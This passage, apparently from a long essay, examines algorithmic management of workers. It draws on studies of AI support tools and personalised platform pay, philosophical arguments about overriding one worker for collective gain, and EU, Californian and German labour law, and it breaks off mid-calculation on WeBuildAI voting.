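*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The company gave agents access at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, so the researchers could compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who did not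 yet have it.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain in output, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer tool might produce different gains.

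The total rose by the company's measure, and other people also benefited. Customers wrote friendlier messages and asked for a manager almost 25% less often. New agents were also less likely to quit, although the company may have tended to give access to people it expected to stay.

The best agents supplied much of what the assistant taught, got little measurable benefit in return, and may even have lost money. The study had no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and warned that companies often raise targets when too many people meet them. Suppose the target is 2 problems an hour and an expert solves 2.2. Novices who use her methods raise the average by 15%, so the company raises the target to 2.3. She now misses it, although she still solves 2.2 problems an hour.

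Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. Whether that benefits the agents depends on whether the company takes on more work or cuts jobs. The researchers suggest companies may need to pay people for contributing to a model's training, which would give the experts a share of the gain.

A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gives some reason to doubt that such tools raise every total that matters. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 fairly new agents who dealt with refunds, exchanges and similar problems. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. These agents identified problems 8.2% faster, and their customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But customers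 were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Whether the total rose therefore depends on whether a manager counts ratings or solved problems.

The weakest fifth of agents gained 0.812 points in ratings and the best fifth lost 0.283. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers sorted agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks, and extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average anyway. A simple average of the effects on the five groups would also be well above the overall gain of 0.042. Still, the best agents' customers also came back slightly more often, which suggests that the tool did some harm.

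The best agents could ignore the suggestions and used them in only about 18% of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would lower this group's ratings by about 1.5 points. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a company could reduce quality by ordering its best workers to follow a tool that helps most of their colleagues.

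### When software sets the pay

A system can increase the total and still leave workers worse off if it also changes who gets the gains. Pay is the clearest example. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) describes a practice in which companies use detailed data to set hourly pay that is unpredictable and differs from person to person.

Suppose passengers will pay £20 for a trip, and three drivers would accept no less than £8, £12 and £15 respectively. If the platform has to pay all drivers the same, it earns most by offering £12, which attracts two of them. If it learns each driver's minimum, it can offer each of them only that amount. The total gain from a trip is the fare minus the driver's minimum.

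| | Everyone gets £12 | Everyone gets their own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 2 | 3 |
| Total gain | £20 | £25 |
| Platform's share | £16 | £25 |
| Drivers' share | £4 | £0 |

Personalised pay raises the total by a quarter because a third passenger gets a ride, but the drivers lose their whole share. If the platform then lowered its fares, passengers would get some of the gain.

Uber made a change of roughly this kind in 2022, when it replaced its American drivers' fixed rates per mile and minute with pay set by an algorithm. It introduced the change in different markets at different times between March and September, which Kala (2025) used to estimate the effects. Average earnings per trip fell and pay became more unequal, but drivers waited less between trips and passengers paid lower fares. Drivers who rejected few offers lost the most, as one would expect if the algorithm learned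 how little each driver would accept. Shorter waits may have made up for part of the loss by letting drivers fit more trips into an hour.

British drivers seem to have done worse. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who had obtained their records under data protection law. Uber's "dynamic" pricing, introduced in London in early 2023, separated the driver's pay from the passenger's fare. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and including time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

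Uber still kept 25% of the fare on average, but it took a larger share on expensive trips. The amount it kept after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. The two periods were up to four years apart, so inflation may account for part of that rise. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as the number of drivers on the road, and that drivers with grievances may have been more likely to volunteer their data. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

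An American study covers a longer period but far fewer people. Sellers (2026) reports in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* that Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined the records of three drivers who had completed 50,000 trips. They kept 80% to 85% of the fare in Uber's early years, but by 2026 drivers in many American cities kept less than half. Three drivers are too few to represent a national workforce, and Uber calculates its share differently, after deducting insurance and outside fees.

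A policy at Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, provides evidence that drivers need not lose. In February 2024 Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses data on 47 million rides to compare Los Angeles, which got the policy first, with neighbouring areas. Drivers worked between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours for Lyft, depending on the statistical model, and earned more per hour and per trip. More riders opened the app, and the paper reports no harm to riders or Lyft.

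However, the gain to society may be smaller than the gain to Lyft. Preliminary results suggest that many of the extra hours came from drivers who also worked for competitors, so some of that driving probably replaced rides for those competitors. The study is still evidence that a platform can raise the total without paying drivers less.

Workers and the public often can't check who gained. *Forced Volatility* (2026), a study of rapid grocery delivery workers, describes pay that depends partly on algorithms and partly on managers' adjustments during rain or strikes. The study included a chatbot built to help workers record their earnings, because they could hardly collect the evidence otherwise. Similar problems can arise in ordinary jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) explains how data from time clocks and monitoring tools flow into payroll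 software, where a rule or threshold may deduct time or remove a bonus without anyone announcing a pay cut.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gives employers a reason to be careful about taking a lack of complaints as a sign that workers have not lost much. In the experiment, 382 people had the task of making a pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated each worker as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents). Some workers had a human manager, and others had an AI manager that applied rules people had written.

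The human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round and the AI paid 18 cents, about 40% less. The workers' own ratings of their skill implied an average of about 28 cents, so the human managers were not simply being generous. Yet workers under the AI considered their treatment about as fair as workers under the human managers did, and they showed no clear drop in motivation. A second AI manager, which had learned from people's ratings of game videos, cut pay by 60%, and both fairness ratings and motivation fell.

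The participants were mostly young men, worked for about 40 minutes and could not talk to one another. People who depend on a wage and can compare payslips might well object sooner. But the experiment shows how an employer could cut its wage bill without reducing effort much, which would move money from workers to the employer without necessarily producing anything more for society. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see a low rating as disrespectful when it comes from software.

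### Adding up gains and losses across people

Even if a system raises a total that benefits society, that does not settle whether the gain makes up for what one worker loses. Utilitarians say it can, because they judge a choice by the sum of everyone's welfare and count each person equally.

They have a good reply to anyone who thinks that no gain to others can outweigh a person's loss. Somebody has to take the fire calls, so if the insurer spares Ines, it must either give the call to a colleague or leave a family on hold, and the colleague and the family have claims too. Refusing to compare these losses would not prevent them, and would make it easier for a large loss to fall on somebody whom nobody was thinking about.

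The economist John Harsanyi supported this view in the 1950s with an argument about fairness. He imagined someone who has to choose between two arrangements without knowing which of the people in them they will be. If they have an equal chance of being any of *n* people, and choose rationally under risk, they will pick the arrangement with the highest expected welfare:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is how well life goes for person *i*. Both arrangements have the same number of people, *n*, so the one with the higher average also has the higher total.

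Suppose ten people share an office. If one of them takes every distressing call, that person's welfare is 2 out of 10 and everyone else's is 7, so the average is 6.5. If they share the calls, everyone's welfare is 6. Harsanyi's chooser would prefer that one person take all the calls, despite a one-in-ten chance of being that person.

This argument gives an employer less support than it may seem to. Harsanyi's total measures welfare, including that of the worker who takes the calls, so the argument supports maximising the number of claims closed only if that number closely tracks how well people's lives go. It also requires comparing different people's welfare on a common scale, which a profile of skills does not do.

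Worker profiles also remove the uncertainty that makes the argument attractive. Before anyone has a score, all ten people might vote to have one specialist, because each would probably benefit. Once the software has estimated everyone's patience, Ines knows that she will be the specialist. She might have agreed to take that chance, but nobody asked her before the software scored her.

John Rawls rejected utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) on the grounds that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person has the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians reason about a group in the same way, although no single member has both the loss and the gain. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

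Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he did not let them assume an equal chance of each position. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would then accept only inequalities that benefited the worst-off group. Someone in the office who looked only at the worst position would share the calls, because the worst position would then be 6 rather than 2. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that it is irrational to consider only the worst outcome, because a person who did so would turn down a much better job in another city in case the plane there crashed.

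Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, so they do not forbid an insurer to give Ines a bad shift. They apply more naturally to the laws that determine how much power employers have and how people get access to good jobs.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick drew the stricter conclusion that rights limit what people may do to someone, however large the total gain. He argued that society consists only of separate people, with no larger social being that makes a sacrifice now and benefits later. Sacrificing one person for the rest therefore "uses him and benefits the others".

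But Nozick also thought that people could give up many of their rights by contract. If Ines freely agreed to take whichever claims the insurer sent her, he would see no violation of her rights when it sent her a fire claim. His objection is much stronger against a state that forces people to work than against an employer acting within a fair agreement. Accepting it would also mean rejecting taxes that pay for other people's medical care, as Nozick did, and most people accept those taxes.

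### Priority, limits and compensation

Many philosophers hold views between these positions. Derek Parfit described the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. One way to apply this view is to transform people's welfare scores before adding them up, so that a gain from 2 to 3 counts for more than a gain from 6 to 7.

The result depends on how much priority the worst off get. If the office uses square roots, the specialist plan still scores higher, with an average of 2.52 against 2.45 for sharing. If it uses −1/u, which gives much more weight to low welfare, sharing scores higher, with an average of −0.167 against −0.179. An employer who promises to give priority to the worst off has therefore committed to very little until it specifies how much priority they get.

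In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues against adding up small benefits to many people to justify leaving one person in severe pain. In his example, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that they should do so at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to the technician's pain.

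The same reasoning could protect Ines if constant distressing calls gave her lasting insomnia. Saving 10,000 customers two minutes each adds up to 333 hours, but no customer has a complaint nearly as serious as hers. The limit is harder to apply to risk. People accept delivery vans for many small conveniences, even though vans sometimes kill someone. Scanlon's view is most convincing when the employer can tell in advance who will suffer the harm, or can see that it has already begun.

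Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982 that people may give their own interests some extra weight. Suppose Ines may count her own losses at three times their size. She could then decline a task that lowers her welfare by 8 units and raises other people's by 20, because her loss would count as 24, but she ought to accept it if it raised theirs by 30. This concerns what she ought to volunteer for, and a supervisor may be wrong to insist that someone take more than their share of the fire calls even if doing so would be admirable.

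Compensation can make it unnecessary to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose Ines is worth €40 a day more to the insurer if she handles all the fire claims, and she would agree to do so for an extra €25. If the insurer pays her €30, both gain. If she would need €50, overriding her destroys more value than it creates, at least by their own valuations. Offering compensation is therefore also a way to test whether the total has risen.

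Economists sometimes require only that the winners could compensate the losers, a test that dates from 1939 work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The insurer could pass this test without paying Ines anything, which wouldn't help her pay her rent. Money is also poor compensation for some losses, such as lasting illness. And where the public gets the main benefit, as in a hospital, the employer may not earn enough from the override to compensate the worker, so it would be fairer for taxpayers to contribute.

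### What gives an employer the right to decide

Even if Ines ought to take the call, it does not follow that the insurer has the right to make her take it. Similarly, a neighbour who knows that Ines ought to give more to charity has no right to take the money from her account.

The simplest defence of the insurer is Coase's point that being employed includes taking direction. Herbert Simon modelled this in 1951 as an agreement that lets the employer choose from a limited set of tasks. This suits both sides if the worker does not much mind which task she gets and the employer won't know until later which it needs. Fires and subsidence are both ordinary work for a claims handler. On this account, the insurer can send Ines a fire call whether or not that benefits society, just as it can tell her which desk to use.

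But the same account also limits the insurer's authority. Ines accepted the range of tasks because she expected a mixture. If the software finds the task she likes least and gives it to her every day, her job is much worse than the one she agreed to, even though every order falls within her contract. The problems with treating an old signature as consent to a new system also apply here.

An insurer that says it is overriding Ines for the good of society assumes more authority than Simon's agreement gives it. A democratic government that conscripts people in an emergency has to answer to voters and courts. The insurer's authority comes from a contract to handle insurance claims, which does not entitle it to decide how Ines can best serve the public.

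In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson questions even the ordinary authority of employers. She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so firms have governments, as countries do. A government is private if the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand reasons. Anderson thinks most American workers live under private government at work, and that some firms also control what they do outside work. In her view, being free to resign does not change this, just as the freedom to emigrate does not turn a dictatorship into a democracy.

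In a response published in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that competition for staff restrains employers more than Anderson allows, and that many workers value the pay and conditions that large firms offer. As with consent, competition protects workers only if they can afford to leave, and it protects them less if every insurer in the city buys the same allocation software.

Anderson accepts that managers give orders, since complex production needs some hierarchy, but she objects to power without accountability. An override is therefore easier to defend if Ines can learn why the software chose her and can appeal to somebody who can change the decision. At present she can type her reasons into a box, but she doesn't know who reads them.

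Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to leave decisions with workers. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no central planner can collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and exists only in scattered pieces. Ines may know that she has slept three hours, that the family on the line speaks a dialect she can't follow, or that the subsidence file resembles a fraud she saw last year. If none of this is in her profile, the plan predicted to produce the highest total may not do so.

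Hayek argued against planning whole economies, and he did not think that firms should stop planning. Software can also collect much scattered information, such as how many families are waiting, which Ines doesn't know. So his argument supports giving her a decline button that she can use without penalty, because a refusal may contain information that the software lacks, but it does not show that she should choose all her own claims.

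Hayek argued that prices let people use scattered knowledge, because they can respond to a price without knowing why it changed. Pay that workers can't predict serves this purpose badly. Binns and colleagues tested how well past trips predicted drivers' pay, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but a model trained on 2022 failed completely for 2023, the year dynamic pricing arrived. The results were erratic, as models trained on 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 fairly well. But if drivers' experience lost its value, the new pricing made it harder for them to use what they knew about when and where to work.

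### A nurse, a teacher, a soldier and an analyst

During an epidemic, a hospital might move a nurse from an outpatient clinic to intensive care against her wishes. The hospital has a strong case if patients would otherwise die, she has the necessary training, and the move lasts only weeks. People who become nurses also know that emergencies are part of the work.

The case is much weaker if the hospital has no protective equipment for her, or if she is pregnant and the infection is dangerous in pregnancy. It also weakens if the software picks her in every wave because she copes best, since her colleagues could then avoid the ward for years while she became exhausted. If intensive care is short of nurses every winter because managers have cut posts, the hospital is using her to make up for a budget decision. It should pay people to volunteer instead.

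An education authority wants to move a gifted teacher to a struggling school. The children there may be among the worst off in the city, so the priority view favours the move, and a good year at school can matter for a long time. But the posting could last for most of her career and might require her to move house. Her current pupils would also lose her, and she may do less well at the new school.

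The authority can also ask workers to move instead of ordering them to. In an American randomised trial that Glazerman and colleagues reported in 2013, districts offered high-performing teachers $20,000 to move to low-achieving schools and stay for two years. Most declined, but enough accepted to fill nearly all the vacancies. Test scores rose in primary schools but not in middle schools. When an offer can fill the posts, an authority has little reason to force anyone. An order would be easier to defend if the offer had failed, the school was nearby and the posting had a fixed end.

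When an army sends an officer to a remote base, its authority is unusually clear, because she agreed when she joined to go where it sent her, and the army acts under a government and military law. Defence also depends on filling posts that nobody wants. The same order to a conscript would need a stronger justification, since he never agreed to serve. An order that served a general's private interests would be unjustified.

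Since 2019, the US Army has let many of its officers and units rank one another before it fills posts. Its authority over soldiers is not a reason to ignore what they want. An insurer has much less authority, so it can hardly argue that asking workers for their preferences is impractical or would undermine discipline.

Suppose a company keeps an analyst on dull reconciliation work against her wishes because nobody else does it well. She is worth €300 a week more on this work than the next best person, or €31,200 over two years. If the company could train a colleague to her standard for €6,000, letting her move would cost it only that amount, plus a little during the training. If she would give up €100 a week to do something more interesting, keeping her there for two years costs her €10,400. Overriding her then lowers the total, even without considering her rights.

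The company could reasonably keep her on the work for the few weeks it takes to train someone else. It would have a better case for keeping her longer if the work protected people from serious harm and nobody else could learn it, though it should then pay her well and promise her an end date. Without those conditions, she is worse off because the company decided not to train anyone.

Ines's situation partly resembles both the nurse's and the analyst's. One fire call does her little harm and a family needs help now, so her supervisor can reasonably tell her to take it. If the calls continue for a year, she could lose the senior post as a result. The insurer could prevent that by training two or three of her colleagues to handle fires.

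## Who sets the goal: law, bargaining and worker participation

Ines cannot make the insurer train her colleagues to handle fire claims. She can accept or decline the claims she gets, but by then someone has already decided what the system will maximise and which facts about her it will use. Those decisions affect all sixty handlers, who could take part in them through a works council, a union or another elected body.

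### What sixty people can settle together

A rule against using anyone's patience score can keep those scores out of the system. Ines can't do this by withholding her own, because the software would treat a missing score as a low one.

The weight on satisfaction also concerns the whole team. If the insurer raised it for Ines alone, the software would move her fire calls to colleagues who may dislike them just as much. The handlers and the insurer can instead discuss how much output the team should give up to make everyone's work tolerable, and whether to set a minimum level of satisfaction that no gain in output can override.

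A right to refuse works better when everyone has it. One handler who keeps declining claims looks difficult, but if an agreement lets each of the sixty handlers refuse three claims a week without giving a reason, refusing becomes ordinary. If each handler closes 14 claims a day, the team closes 4,200 in a five-day week. If everyone used every refusal, the software would have to reassign only 180 of them, or about 4%, and the insurer can plan for that.

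Ines also has very little influence over what happens to the money the system saves. If she alone refuses to work with the system, the insurer loses roughly a sixtieth of the benefit. If all sixty refuse, the insurer could lose all of it, so together they can ask for training, shorter hours or higher pay in return for cooperating.

How much of this a worker can demand depends on the law. As of December 2026, a delivery rider in Italy, an office worker in Germany and an office worker in California have very different rights.

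### The AI Act's duties for employers start in December 2027

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", to monitor and evaluate workers, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. The insurer's software would therefore remain subject to the rules because it profiles Ines.

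Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which has to manage risks, check its data and document how the system works. The employer has to follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. Workers can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, stresses that employers have few duties compared with vendors. None of these rules gives workers a say in the system's goal, so an insurer could comply with all of them while giving its handlers' satisfaction a weight of zero.

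These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. That date applies both to organisations that use AI and to those that supply it, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Private employers may have longer with older software, because a system already on the market by that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

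Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The insurer could not lawfully use the sound of Ines's voice to detect irritation. It can still estimate her patience from call lengths and complaints, since neither is biometric data.

Some tools will remain outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. A program that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act, and an AI route planner that treats all drivers as interchangeable does not allocate tasks by individual traits. Systems that combine several kinds of software are the hardest to classify. The insurer's system uses ordinary mathematical optimisation to compare possible plans and a trained model to predict each handler's time. If the insurer replaced the model with simple averages from a spreadsheet, it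 could argue that it no longer used AI, although Ines would get nearly the same claims. The Commission's non-binding February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI give that argument some support.

Aloisi and De Stefano identify a similar gap in data protection law. A system can process personal data lawfully and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, because the GDPR regulates how employers handle data, not how hard they make people work.

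### Platform workers have more rights on paper

The Platform Work Directive goes much further, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms. A platform must tell them which automated systems it uses, what data and main parameters those systems take into account, and how important each parameter is. This comes close to a right to see the weights in the objective. People working through a platform can also get an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and ask for a human review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

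In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites these figures in support of the directive. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, but if they are even roughly right, human review before each deactivation would have prevented many of them.

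The directive also gives workers a collective right to be consulted, through their representatives, before platforms introduce automated systems or change them substantially. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country may have to pay for an expert to advise the representatives. Platforms must also provide a private channel for workers to contact one another. The duty to consult applies to workers who count as employees, which is one reason the directive presumes that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

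A case in Bologna shows why consultation can achieve what individual explanations can't. In 2020 a court there ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider who asked for an explanation might have learned that her reliability score had fallen. Her representatives could have asked why striking lowered the score and got the rule changed for everyone.

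Few workers can use these rights yet. The directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Until they do, a courier generally can't rely on it in a dispute with a private platform. The day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four member states had missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as three of the four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had called on the federal government to produce one, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

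Governments that miss the deadline can face fines, though these can take years to impose. Meanwhile, regulators can use other laws. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### The Quality Jobs Act is still only a plan

Ines gets none of the directive's rights. The European Commission plans a Quality Jobs Act that would cover algorithmic management in ordinary jobs, and it consulted employers' organisations and unions until 28 September 2026. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among the aims.

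The Commission had not published a proposal by 7 December 2026. It was due to do so on 15 December, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report. The report's headline shows unions already asking for changes. Even a strong proposal would need approval from the Parliament and the member states' governments, and countries would probably get more time to put it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took three years from proposal to adoption and allowed two more for national laws. On that timetable, Ines would wait until about the end of 2031.

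Pape describes a wide gap between unions and employers. The European Trade Union Confederation wants a law on algorithmic management based on the principle that humans stay in control. The employers' group BusinessEurope says that job quality in Europe is generally good and warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine negotiations between employers and unions. Other issues also compete with algorithmic management for attention. When 800 workers rallied in Brussels on 1 December, the three union federations behind the rally, including the construction workers' EFBWW, said they would judge the Act by what it did about subcontracting and labour agencies.

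### California gives rights to individuals

California, which has some of the most detailed rules in the United States, relies mainly on individual rights. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply mostly to larger businesses and explicitly cover the assignment of work. An employer must notify workers before it uses such a system and, if they ask, explain how it reached a decision about them.

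Workers can opt out of some automated decisions, but an employer can refuse to let them opt out of automated work allocation if the system serves its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Ines could learn why she got the fire call, but she would still have to take it. The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. They don't apply if a supervisor understands the software's output, weighs it against other information and has the authority to change it. A supervisor who moves one claim in a day probably doesn't do enough to meet that test, but an insurer could try to avoid the rules by asking him to approve every allocation.

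Separate civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, clarify that California's ban on employment discrimination applies to automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. In the same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have limited how far employers could rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers.

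Neither set of regulations gives workers' representatives a say in the system's goal. Any such say depends on federal labour law, which requires a company with a union to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, ruled in 1997 that this duty covers hidden cameras at work. Through bargaining, the Teamsters union got UPS to agree in 2023 not to use cameras that face its drivers, and the union's contracts restrict dismissals based only on location tracking. These limits protect only the workers whom a union represents.

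### Works councils can block software

Employees in Germany have a stronger right. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, the staff of a private workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to cover any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Software that records Ines's 22 minutes for a burst pipe clearly counts.

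If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. If the employer switches the software on without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. The employer also needs the council's agreement on general criteria for assessing staff and on the timing of shifts. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has been able to call in an expert at the employer's cost without proving that it needs one.

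The Act doesn't directly let the council decide who gets which claim, or whether the insurer aims for speed or quality. The council can influence these decisions because the same software records performance. A council in Ines's office could agree to let the insurer record average handling times on condition that it dropped patience scores, limited each handler to four fire calls a day and disclosed any change to the weights.

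This influence disappears if the employer can't see any records. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts through a browser, and the employer had no access to the data. A council may therefore have less power over a tool that changes how everyone works than over one that measures their work.

### What the power to say no is worth

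A small bargaining model shows why a right to agree differs from a right to be consulted. Suppose the insurer has two designs for its allocation system. The original produces higher output, and a redesign limits everyone's fire calls. The handlers' loss is the total compensation they would need for the extra strain.

| Per year | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's gain | €120,000 | €110,000 |
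| Handlers' loss | €30,000 | €5,000 |
| Combined gain | €90,000 | €105,000 |

The redesign is worth €25,000 to the handlers and earns the insurer €10,000 less than the original, so it is better overall by €15,000. But an insurer that only has to consult its staff has no financial reason to adopt it. The handlers could offer the insurer something in return, but they would be giving something up to avoid a harm that the insurer had caused.

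If the handlers can block both designs, they and the insurer have a reason to choose the redesign and share its gains. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two sides in this position will settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Here each would get nothing, so if *t* is the value that the insurer passes to the handlers, they maximise

(110,000 − *t*) × (*t* − 5,000)

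The product is largest when *t* is €57,500, which leaves each side €52,500 better off. The insurer passes on about €958 per handler. Without a veto, the insurer already has €120,000 before any negotiation. Any payment would leave it worse off, so the model predicts none.

Real negotiations are more complicated than the model. German works councils usually can't bargain over wages, which they leave to unions, so a council would more likely ask for training places or limits on monitoring. Neither side would know the other's figures exactly, and a council that held out too long might lose in the conciliation committee. Still, the model is a reason to think that consultation alone mostly produces changes an employer would accept anyway. Aloisi and De Stefano add that consultation gives workers no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, when the employer has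 already paid for it.

### A simulated system in three German factories

An OECD working paper, *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested whether workers and management can find a design that suits both. The researchers ran a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system that they altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that, in their judgement, preserved the firm's productivity gains and improved the workers' jobs.

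This evidence is useful because participants could try a version of the system before deciding on it. A claims handler who has spent an hour with a simulated queue can probably say more about the system than one who has seen a vendor's slides. The evidence also supports the idea that managers may accept designs other than the one with the highest projected output.

Aloisi and De Stefano say the experiment found that consultation preserved productivity gains. That is somewhat too strong, because nobody measured output from a live system, and the people who judged that the gains were safe had helped to design the system. The firms also had works councils, so their managers knew that the law gave the other side power to block monitoring software. Managers who could end the discussion and install the original design might have conceded less. The working paper calls for tests with more people,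 sectors and countries.

In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed empirical research on worker representation on company boards and on the shop floor. They found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, though moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability were possible. One of their explanations is that codetermination laws often give workers little authority. But the review mostly concerns ordinary business decisions, and software may give works councils more to bargain over. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady describe how worker representatives in Germany and Norway used both bargaining rights and data protection law to limit employers' use of algorithms to manage service workers.

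### WeBuildAI lets each person's model vote

A works agreement sets limits on software that the employer still designs. WeBuildAI, which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues presented in 2019, lets the people affected help write the software's objective. They developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Sending a donation to the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people who have had no delivery for weeks.

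The researchers worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff. They first established which facts should count, such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Each participant then saw pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the food. A machine-learning program used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. They then compared it with the learned model and picked the one that represented their views better.

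When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks every possible recipient. The software combines the rankings with a method called the Borda count, in which a last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. A staff member sees the recipients with the most points and makes the final decision. When the researchers applied the finished algorithm to past donations, it sent more food than the staff had to places in greater need, without making journeys longer. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding.

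The insurer could use the same method to allocate fire calls. Suppose a call comes in and three handlers are free. Ines is the fastest but has already taken four today. The handlers' models rank Nadia first, Tomas second and Ines last. The models built by managers and customers rank Ines first, Nadia second and Tomas last.

| Points from | Ines | Nadia | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers' models | 0 | 2 | 1 |
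| Managers' and customers' models | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Let *h* be the handlers' share of the voting weight. Nadia's score is 2*h* + (1 − *h*), or 1 + *h*, and Ines's score is 2(1 − *h*). Nadia gets the call when

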